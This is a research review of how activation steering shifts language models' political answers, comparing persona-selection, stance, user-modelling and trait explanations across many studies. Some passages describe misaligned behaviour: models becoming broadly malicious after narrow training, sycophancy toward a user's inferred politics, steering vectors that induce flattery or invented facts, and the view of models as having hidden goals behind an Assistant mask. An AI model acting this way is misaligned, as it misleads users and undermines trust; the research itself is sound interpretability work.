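Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it took the Political Compass Test in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They built the steering vectors from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, all in English. They report that in all five languages the answers moved toward the side they steered for. They show the results in plots with no numerical table, so the shifts are hard to compare with those in other studies.

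The model answered by choosing one of four numbered options, which left little room for partisan vocabulary. Vectors built from English texts also changed answers in other languages. Both facts count against the idea that steering only makes certain words more likely, but they don't rule out a bias toward particular options. If conservative steering makes the model agree more often, its score will change whenever agreement with the propositions tends to count toward one side. Gurgurov and colleagues counted agreement and disagreement for the unsteered models and found slightly more disagreement. Doing the same count for the steered answers would help show whether steering creates such a bias.

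Steering also caused many irrelevant answers and refusals. The table shows the average number out of 62 at their main strength of 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, liberal steering made more than half of the answers unusable while conservative steering made almost none unusable, and in Romanian the pattern was reversed. A change in political position alone wouldn't cause this asymmetry. At a strength of 30, steering in either direction made more than half of the Romanian answers unusable. The results for English and Slovenian are the most informative because nearly all the answers in those languages remained valid at the main strength.

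Forced choice is another difficulty. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam points out that a model answering such a test can't say that there are arguments on both sides, even if it would say so in free text. Tam found a chat model to be balanced on open prompts, and that model is from the same Llama 3.1 8B family that Gurgurov and colleagues placed on the compass. Steering could change which option such a model picks when forced to choose but leave its ordinary answers balanced. Gurgurov and colleagues list forced answers as a limitation for a similar reason.

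Nadeem and colleagues scored free text by counting keywords, which can misjudge a reply's stance. Under their formula, a reply that contains "traditional" once and no other keyword gets the most conservative score possible, even if it criticises traditional values. A reply with no keywords counts as perfectly neutral. Their best vector halved the social bias score in English, but that is weak evidence about the model's position.

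### Changes that nobody asked for

Steering also affects features of the writing that researchers didn't intend to change. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in three chat models with eight or nine billion parameters. They built vectors for 11 behaviours from questions with two opposing answers. One vector was for opposition to LGBTQ rights, but none was a general liberal–conservative direction.

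Another model compared steered and unsteered answers and listed the differences. The list was then reduced to 15 features on which that model's judgements agreed reasonably well with a person's, including formality, emotional tone, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. Each feature was tested for 11 behaviours in three models, and 424 of the 495 tests found a statistically significant change.

Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests and contradiction in 91%, although both remained uncommon. Other features increased or decreased depending on the model and the behaviour. Support from evidence, for example, fell in 49% of the tests and rose in 33%. In one example, Qwen rejected a statement about utilitarian ethics both with and without steering, but only the unsteered answer named philosophers as evidence.

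Kim and colleagues' steered essays show similar changes. The essays were longer under liberal than conservative steering, especially on gun control and climate change, and one contradicted itself about same-sex marriage. These differences may look like the habits of a liberal or conservative writer when they are partly side effects of steering in general.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested steering on summaries and found that it generally didn't change unrelated properties of the text, apart from a link between toxicity and sentiment. Text quality fell only at higher steering strengths. Style may drift less in summaries than in answers to open questions because a summary has to follow its source.

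Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the side effects. For each feature, they built a second vector, again as a difference of averages, and added or subtracted it while the first was still active. Across six features, this returned the feature to its unsteered level in about 78% of cases. The model kept its steered preference in about 93% of those successful cases.

Adarsh and colleagues only tried to correct answers where steering had moved a feature from one end of the scale to the other. They increased the correction for each answer until it worked and reported the best of three methods for each feature, so 78% is close to a best case. The 93% measures how often the model still favoured the same one of the two listed answers, not what its text argued. Separation was also much harder in some cases, such as restoring formality in Qwen, where only 61% of the successes kept the steered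 preference.

Still, this is good evidence that register and a model's choice between two answers can often be changed separately. In the middle layers, where Adarsh and colleagues steered, the behaviour vectors were almost perpendicular to the register vectors, so they contained almost nothing of the register directions. This suggests that the side effects on register arose later, either in the following layers or as the text developed.

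Balancing the examples for tone may therefore not be enough for political steering. It would remove register from the vector, which is worthwhile for a direction built from tweets, because some of the register features Tam found overlap with that direction. But even a vector with no register in it could make the model less formal or less careful with evidence. Researchers would have to correct the register while the model writes and then check whether the text still expresses the political position. Adarsh and colleagues have not done this for a party or ideology direction.

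### Why the same outputs fit four readings

A change in stance easily explains the opposite verdicts on Medicare and the car workers' strike. It also explains the citation of the libertarian Cato Institute against a higher minimum wage without a new persona, because an Assistant that has moved to the right will look for reasons and sources that support its new position. The Supreme Court answers and the essay that argues for and against same-sex marriage are harder to explain this way. A change in stance could still produce them if the vector moved the position only partway or if the direction is noisy, and both are plausible for small models under strong steering.

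Speaker selection explains why so much else changes along with the verdict, including the religious belief, the radio programme and the choice of cities. It also explains the ADVANCE Act essays, since a Democrat and a Republican could support the same law for different reasons, but one speaker whose priorities had changed could do the same. Biographical details that the argument doesn't need, such as a name, a home or a job, would be better evidence of a new character, but the published political essays contain very few of them.

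On the trait reading, a blunter Assistant could have written the one-sentence dismissal of the strike, and a warmer one could have written the praise of solidarity. The trait reading explains less well the claim that marriage should be only between a man and a woman. The trait behind that claim would have to be something like respect for tradition, which is already close to a political position.

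The output-bias reading explains why the liberal ADVANCE Act essay gained words like "equitable" while its verdict stayed the same. The failure of late-layer steering and the questionnaire results count against the simplest version of this reading. An indirect version remains possible, because an early partisan phrase also influences the text that follows it. Once an answer has called Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers", even an unsteered model would probably go on to criticise the policy. Kim and colleagues added the vector at every token, so we can't tell from their essays how much of the later argument came from the vector and how much from the text already generated.

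## Steering as a change in who is being simulated

The speaker-selection reading has more theoretical support than the other three. That support comes from a general account of chat models as simulators of characters and from equations that model steering as a change in the odds of one hypothesis over another. Neither deals with politics, so the reading also needs evidence that a steered model writes like a model playing a partisan.

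### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a person who talks to a chat model is mostly talking to a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the model writes. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus, and state it more precisely.

In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence, so training the model to give answer y to input x makes the hypotheses that predict y more probable and the others less so. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of the conversation both affect which version of the Assistant appears.

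Some of the best evidence that training can change who a model simulates comes from narrow training that alters unrelated behaviour. A model trained to use archaic bird names also began to state that the United States has 38 states. The names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who uses them probably lived in the 19th century. The evidence closest to steering comes from GPT-4o models that became broadly malicious after narrow training. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an internal feature that increases this behaviour when added and suppresses it when subtracted. The feature is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

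By the same logic, a vector that makes a model write about merit and liberty could work by making a conservative speaker more probable. But a feature for malice, or a vector for conservatism, could also represent a trait that the Assistant acquires without becoming a different character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the personas it runs. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, is at the other extreme and holds that the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that none of them has.

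One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the operating system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the Assistant prefers and a harmful one. It gave the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1%, even though it was writing as the user. The base model gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences may leak into other characters, or the model may have preferences apart from any character. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, expresses confidence that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is a complete account or that it will hold up as post-training grows.

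Marks and colleagues also observe that post-trained models often write like base models outside the chat format. Given a request for a poem about cats without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a data file and continued the file. This makes it more plausible that Tam's unfinished sentences never involved the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also describe interventions that corrupt the simulation without changing the character, which they compare to intoxicating a story's author. Strong steering could do the same. If so, the essay that argued both for and against same-sex marriage may have had one badly simulated speaker instead of two.

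### Steering as a shift in the odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) put prompting and steering into one equation. Let c be a concept, such as a particular persona, and c′ its absence. Given the text so far, x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of c:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

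The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which describe how likely the concept was before the text began. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better c predicts the text than c′ does.

Suppose the model represents the concept linearly, so that a probe with weights w reads the log odds from an activation h as w · h plus a constant. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which raises the log odds by α(w · v). Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because this amount is the same whatever the text contains.

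Examples in the prompt act as evidence instead. If a prompt contains N earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, each one favours c, though later examples add less than earlier ones. The full equation is

log odds of c = b + kα + γNˢ

where b is the starting log odds, k is the effect of one unit of steering strength, γ is the weight of the examples, and s is a power below one that makes their effect taper off. The probability of c is 1 / (1 + e^−(log odds)). This produces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid: as α increases, the probability barely moves, then rises quickly through 50%, then levels off. The effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, so a model that has seen more examples needs less steering to cross 50%.

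Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer yes to half of them and no to the other half, so a general push toward "yes" could not have produced the results. The steering vectors were differences between average activations, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples.

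They fitted the four constants b, k, γ and s, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. The equation also predicted how many examples it took to cross 50% at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

This is good evidence that steering and examples combine in a simple way, within limits. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and it covers only one concept and its absence. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

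### An invented example

Suppose an unsteered model has a 5% chance of writing as a conservative speaker and a 95% chance of writing as a liberal one. The log odds of the conservative speaker are ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. A steering vector that adds 2.94 raises them to zero, a 50% chance. Adding 2.94 again raises the chance to 95%, but a third addition would raise it by less than five points.

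The effect of the same push depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2.94 to the conservative speaker's log-odds raises its probability from 0.1% to only about 1.9%, but from 20% to 83%. If post-training had made partisan speakers very unlikely, this could explain why single features affected Tam's base model more than the chat model.

Suppose raters score each essay from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), and the liberal speaker always gets a 2 while the conservative speaker always gets a 6. The last column shows what a single speaker with a gradually changing stance would need to write to produce the same averages.

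| Added log odds | Chance of conservative speaker | Average rating | Standard deviation | Single speaker's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 every time |
| 2.94 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 every time |
| 5.89 | 95% | 5.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 every time |

In the middle row, half the essays score 2 and half score 6. No essay in this example is moderate, yet the average is the same as if every essay were. A plot of average rating against steering strength therefore can't distinguish two speakers from a single shifting stance, but the spread of ratings can. The spread is largest in the middle if there are two speakers, but need not change if a single stance is shifting.

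*R²A (2026)*, which builds on the persona selection model, writes this kind of mixture in general form:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) × p(text | prompt, persona)

with an integral in place of the sum. It calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization, and notes that a model need not have a separate module for each. On the speaker-selection reading, political steering changes the first factor. If it changes the second, the same speaker writes differently, which would fit the stance-change or trait reading.

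The published political essays aren't enough to settle this, because Kim and colleagues generated only one per setting. Estimating the spread would require many essays generated with the same settings.

Even two clear clusters of ratings would not prove that steering selects a speaker. A single speaker who is undecided about abortion could commit to either side in the first sentence of an essay and then stay consistent with it. Under the output-bias reading, an early partisan phrase could have the same effect. Two clusters could also appear because some subjects may have few moderate texts to imitate. A single cluster would not rule out speaker selection either, since the model could be choosing among many speakers, including moderate ones. Checking whether the essays in each cluster also share features unrelated to the question would be more informative.

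### What a prompted partisan looks like

Researchers often ask a model to play a partisan, so they know a good deal about the other traits it shows in that role. If steering selects the same kind of persona, similar traits should appear when the model is steered without being asked to play a partisan.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch (2025)* had models answer questions as personas whose descriptions contained varying amounts of model-written detail. As this detail increased, the personas became more progressive, and their tastes changed too. They more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

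A model given a political persona may also caricature it. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment (2025)* gave models political personas and asked them to resolve life-and-death traffic dilemmas. The conservative persona tended to favour people of higher social status and the progressive persona people of lower status, although real people's choices in these dilemmas differ little by political view. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models (2026)* found that partisan personas also polarised models' endorsements of persuasive political messages.

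Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, measured the exaggeration by comparing personas with the people they represented. They built the personas from answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, then asked each one to rate its warmth toward each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two parties' ratings was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. Every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona described Democrats the same way.

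The exaggeration depended on particular sentences in the prompt. When Michailidis and colleagues removed statements about whom the persona loved and hated, the gap in warmth fell to the survey's level, but the harsh judgements of character remained until they also removed the party label. A steering vector contains no such sentences, so a speaker selected by steering could be a milder partisan than the prompted personas.

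#### Leakage without a new speaker

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, give a reason not to treat every change in unrelated choices as a sign of a new speaker. They changed one non-political attribute of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, and looked at choices that should not depend on it, such as the colour of a phone case.

When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, the unrelated colour choice was stable. But when the prompt described the user as having no preference, the choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending on the model. This shift could occur even when the model's answers correctly stated that the user had no colour preference. Blocking attention to the risk description at the moment of choice removed most of the leakage into the colour choice, but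 also weakened the effect on risky choices.

The simulated user was otherwise the same person throughout, so leakage can come from changing one attribute of a fixed character, which fits the trait reading. This kind of association between politics and place may explain why Tam's model suggested Portland when steered in one direction and Tulsa when steered in the other. Leakage would explain one stereotyped choice more easily than a coherent biography.

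#### The persona inside the model

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested how a partisan prompt affects a model's activations. They told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American conservative Republican" or as a liberal Democrat, and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They also built 33 directions, called semantic axes, from pairs of opposites. The good–bad axis, for example, is the average difference between the activations for positive words and their negative counterparts.

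With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75). With the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79).

Less obviously political associations changed too. The conservative persona linked "hard" with "good", while the liberal persona barely did. Only the liberal persona linked "collective" with "strong" and "successful". The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts, with a correlation of 0.64. These changes go well beyond policy positions, as one would expect if the prompt made the model use a partisan's network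 of associations.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects, with no persona in the prompt. With the conservative persona in the prompt, the same probes classified as false most of the contested factual claims that liberals tend to endorse. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88%.

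These results create a difficulty for the idea that steering selects a persona. Adding one vector to every activation cannot rotate the semantic axes at the layer where researchers add it, because each axis is built from differences and the addition cancels:

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

A persona prompt does rotate the axes. Steering could still rotate them indirectly, because later layers are nonlinear and might reorganise their representations in response to the vector. Kozlowski and colleagues found that persona-consistent representations form after about half the model's depth. Tam steered at layer 18 of 32, so this could happen in the remaining layers. Measuring the axes in later layers of a steered model would show whether it does, but Kozlowski and colleagues studied only personas produced by prompting.

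They did use steering for another purpose, adding one semantic axis while the model judged words on a different one. For example, they pushed toward "soft" and recorded the effect on "good" or "bad". Under each persona, that persona's own associations predicted these side effects best. The correlation was 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one, compared with 0.44 and 0.57 when they used the other persona's associations. The effect of a vector thus depends partly on which persona the model is already simulating. An ideology vector added to the Assistant may work through the Assistant's associations without ever producing a complete partisan persona.

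### What the equations leave open

Bigelow and colleagues' equations match the idea of speaker selection well, but c does not have to be a speaker. The same equation fitted psychopathy and narcissism, which are usually defined as personality traits, and moral nihilism, which is closer to a philosophical stance.

It also fitted a task with no persona. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama sentences from financial news with scrambled sentiment labels, so the model had to learn from examples what each label now meant. The effects of steering and examples followed a similar pattern. A good fit therefore shows that a vector changes the odds of some pattern of answers, but not what produces that pattern.

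Yes/no questions can't distinguish a narcissistic speaker from an Assistant with a more narcissistic manner or an Assistant that has come to agree with narcissistic statements, because all three would answer yes to the same items. The equation also uses the probability of the matching answer as the probability of the concept itself. This is convenient for prediction, but it leaves the experiment without a separate measure of what the model represents about the speaker.

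An S-shaped curve is weak evidence because a vector added at the last layer shifts token scores in proportion to α, so the probability of one answer over the other follows a sigmoid even if the vector has nothing to do with belief. The balanced questions rule out a fixed preference for "yes" as the explanation for the persona results, but an S-curve from a political experiment without balanced questions would not rule out such a preference.

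The persona selection model allows many versions of the Assistant, and one of them could favour lower taxes and be otherwise unchanged. Moving probability to that version counts as persona selection for Marks and colleagues, but it is also what the stance-change reading describes. If every possible set of opinions is a different persona, the speaker-selection reading can't be wrong. To be a separate claim, it has to predict that steering the model's politics also gives it a different identity or attributes the political position doesn't require.

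By that standard, the evidence from steered text is weak. The religious beliefs mentioned in one of Kim's essays and the invented bylines in Tam's completions suggest other speakers, but the questionnaires contain nothing that would reveal one. *Fictionalism about Personas* makes the more basic objection that it is hard to make sense of the claim that a model literally simulates a persona, and that personas are better treated as fictional characters the model generates. The mixture argument still holds if personas are fictional characters, because it requires only different probabilities for texts by different characters.

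### A different user instead of a different speaker

Steering might also change how the model represents the user. The Assistant would then stay the same but tell the user what a conservative would want to hear, a habit usually called sycophancy.

Tam favours this reading, but the direction comes from people who wrote tweets, and the experiments include no users who reveal their politics. To support the claim, Tam would need to show that when a user does reveal their politics, the model's activations move along the tweet direction, and that this movement changes the answer.

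Models can infer users' politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants (2026)*, simulated users revealed their views over seven turns and then asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five levels of opinion, every system put the users in the right order. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action? (2025)* found that ChatGPT tailored its responses to the political views it inferred from earlier statements about subjects such as abortion and gun rights.

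Telling a model the asker's politics can change its answers as much as a role prompt does. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

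The rightward shift was about eight times larger than the leftward one on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure. They suggest that the models assume a left-leaning asker by default. When asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, close to the 87% for the self-described progressive. If an ideology vector works by changing the model's picture of the user, conservative steering should also have a larger effect than progressive steering. But answers that start near the left end of a scale have more room to move right whether or not the vector works this way. Some models may also have taken the opening words "As a conservative Republican" as a role prompt.

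Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two possibilities more carefully. They wrote 450 political dilemmas and asked models to comment on a short news item about each. Some prompts described the user's political identity, and some included an opinion stated by the user. They also assigned five models political personas of their own. A panel of three models scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

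The model's assigned persona explained roughly 11–25% of the variation in where its comments fell on the scale, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then moved them. A model playing a conservative started further right, but a left-leaning user moved its comments left by about as much as with other personas. Interactions between the factors were small, mostly explaining less than 2% of the variation.

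This suggests that how a model represents itself and how it represents the user affect its answers through at least partly separate routes. An ideology vector could act on either, and a single political score would not show which. The scores are also somewhat noisy, since the judges' average correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 on a sample of 100 comments.

The user's side may also have more than one part. Among the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested without an assigned persona, those that responded most to a user's identity tended to respond least to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 moved strongly toward the views it associated with a user's identity, but away from opinions that users stated without revealing an identity. Tweets by members of Congress reveal both an identity and an opinion, so even if Tam's vector describes a user, it could push these two responses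 in opposite directions.

The user variant explains some steered outputs better than others. An unchanged Assistant might well give liberal and conservative readers different reasons to support the ADVANCE Act. But the Assistant would have less reason to cite "my religious beliefs" when rejecting same-sex marriage, since it can please a religious reader without claiming a religion.

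## Steering as movement along a personality or style direction

Steering could also shift an Assistant's politics by changing its temperament or tone, without changing which persona is speaking or how the model represents the user. On this trait reading, steering works much like a bad mood, which can make a person judge striking workers more harshly.

A trait comes in degrees, and many characters share it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) scored 406 fictional characters on each of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness. A character can become somewhat less agreeable and remain the same character. So if steering only changes the degree of a trait, the model should keep its name and history at any steering strength that leaves the text coherent.

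If steering shifts a trait, it should also change answers that have nothing to do with politics. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found that models steered toward agreeableness got better at managing anger and slightly worse at tasks that call for self-direction. Models steered toward openness became more creative but worse at structured tasks such as managing responsibilities. Answers to Tam's questions about cars and home energy barely changed, which is slight evidence against the trait reading, though the steering there was weak.

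### How researchers extract a trait

The standard method uses a persona vector, which usually represents a trait despite its name. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a trait's name and a short description. Software uses these to generate one set of instructions to bring out the trait and another to bring out its opposite, and the model answers questions under both sets. Another language model can check whether each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

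Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five instructions for each side of a trait and 20 questions, which gives 200 answers per trait. A persona vector comes from text the model itself writes, unlike the lawmaker and tweet directions, so it should be closer to how the model behaves than to what it recognises in other people's writing.

Researchers use these vectors to steer a model and to monitor a trait by measuring how far an activation lies along the trait's vector. Anthropic found that the "evil" vector becomes active before an evil answer begins, so it can be used to predict such an answer. Adding the same vector made the model talk about unethical acts. Adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

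A persona vector can still capture a different character rather than a trait of the Assistant. For example, a model instructed to be evil may play a villain instead of a nastier Assistant. The method also needs a model that will display the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" examples, so that vector had to come from a less restricted version of the model. A model that refuses to argue as a partisan would cause the same problem for a political trait.

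### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from characters instead of traits. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. The role's vector was the average activation over the answers that passed.

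They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 such directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between their orderings of the roles. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other.

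The default Assistant lies almost at the consultant end of the first direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the two most extreme roles, it is within 0.03 of the nearest end on this direction, but 0.27 to 0.50 away on the next nine. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. This axis closely matches the first direction.

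To test how steering along the axis changes the speaker, the researchers gave the models roles that an unsteered model plays while still calling itself an AI, then asked questions such as "Who are you?". With an economist prompt, unsteered Qwen said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. A debugger prompt produced "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones. At the highest steering strengths, the text often became mystical and theatrical.

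This result makes it harder to separate a change in a trait from a change of speaker. Steering can move the model away from the Assistant by degrees, but a new identity can appear once it has moved far enough. The prompt also contributed to that identity by supplying a profession. The vector seems to have weakened the Assistant persona, and the model then filled in an identity that suited the prompt. Political steering could similarly change a trait first and then the speaker.

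Steering along the axis can also change political content, even though the axis was built without a political contrast. When prompted to play an eco-extremist, unsteered Llama recommended vandalising a company's property, but when steered toward the Assistant it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. These are selected examples, and the model probably became milder because it dropped the role.

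In Gemma, "moderate" is among the traits closest to the default Assistant, and in both Gemma and Llama "zealot" is among the most distant roles, so a political steering vector might overlap with the Assistant Axis. But a fixed overlap can't explain why Tam's completions sound so unlike an Assistant when steered in either direction. If a is the Assistant Axis, adding αv moves the activation along it by an amount proportional to α(v · a), and steering the other way reverses the sign. If steering right moves the model away from the Assistant, steering left should therefore move it closer. Later layers might still move the activation away from the Assistant after any large push. An overlap with the hallucination vector has the same difficulty explaining Tam's invented quotations, which also appeared in both directions.

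### Traits that move political answers

The most direct test is to steer a model along a direction with no political content and score its politics. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues did this with emotions in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. An emotion is more temporary than a personality trait, but like a trait, it varies in degree and doesn't change the speaker's identity.

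The models were scored on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting advice website. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on policy statements, and the site ranks the parties by how well their official positions match the user's answers (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024). It is more realistic than the Political Compass Test because its statements concern policies at issue in a particular election.

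Steering Mistral-7B-Instruct toward positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions moved them to the right. The party ranking did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions, so the effect was too small to move the model from one party to another. The finding rests on this one model, because Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%.

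The emotions may all work through one quality, which is how positive they are. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues extracted emotion vectors from two other open models and found that the main direction of variation correlates with how positive the emotion is (0.76 and 0.83). A generally positive model might favour generous policies. It might also agree more often, which can distort the score on any questionnaire of this kind.

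Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for moral reasoning, which contrasts judging acts by rules with judging them by consequences. In Mistral, it shifted the model's stance on moral dilemmas, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and stance and an average per-scenario slope of −0.50. It had no such effect on either of the two political tests they used, so a vector can change a model's moral reasoning without changing its political stance.

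Steering moral priorities with clearer political associations gave mixed results. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists associate the last three with conservatism. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models from authority toward care, which should make them more liberal. On a questionnaire about personal values, 76% of the results moved in the predicted direction. When asked to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted, although the main text describes the shifts in political ideology as reliable.

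Those four shifts were also small. The largest slope was −0.683 points on the seven-point scale per unit of relative strength, so the strongest push, 0.2 of the activation's normal size, moved the answer by about 0.14 points. Tam reversed some verdicts with pushes of 15–30%, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because Yu and colleagues changed only the last position of the prompt. Four of the seven chat models barely moved. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training suppresses statements of political identity, which seems plausible because three of the four successes were base models.

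In both studies, steering along the direction changed concrete answers or values more easily than it changed the party match or political label. We would expect this pattern if steering changed the model's temperament. If it selected a partisan persona instead, the label should change too, unless post-training blocks it.

However, a vector meant to change one trait usually changes others too. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), steering Gemma 4 toward loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, its authority score by 8.4 and its purity score by 5.9. These are the three foundations associated with conservatism, so a researcher who thought the vector changed only loyalty would have shifted much of the model's political outlook.

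### Traits are easier to install than people

If a vector could easily make the model speak as a different person, steering toward a particular person should work about as well as steering toward a trait. Bas and Novak compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4.1 to score from 0 to 100 how well each answer showed the target. The table gives average scores for steering and for a prompt that told the same model what to be.

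| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for dispositions but did much worse than prompting for characters. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can adjust a tendency the model already has but does poorly at supplying knowledge or a complex identity. This counts against the idea that an ideology vector can easily give the model a complete partisan persona with a biography.

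A generic conservative is closer to an archetype than to a public figure like Marie Curie, though, and the archetypes here included vegan advocates and religious people. The evidence on archetypes is also inconsistent. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores, at modest strengths, while personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst on both measures, so that result is more secure. Steering also made the text less coherent, with an average score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Past a moderate strength, the target behaviour itself became weaker.

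Zeng and colleagues tested a larger set of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 and used gpt-oss-20b to score the results. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10. They called a trait intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the model refused to display it.

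Qwen had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, while gpt-oss had 18 and 29. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models, partly because a trait that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise. Hyperbole gained most in both models, and impoliteness and hallucination were also among the five largest gains in Qwen. If these styles are easy to produce, even a small amount of them in an ideology vector might noticeably change the steered essays.

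None of the 53 traits was political, and Zeng and colleagues didn't score the steered answers for politics. The traits do include the Big Five, so researchers could use the same vectors to test whether increasing openness or decreasing agreeableness changes a model's political score.

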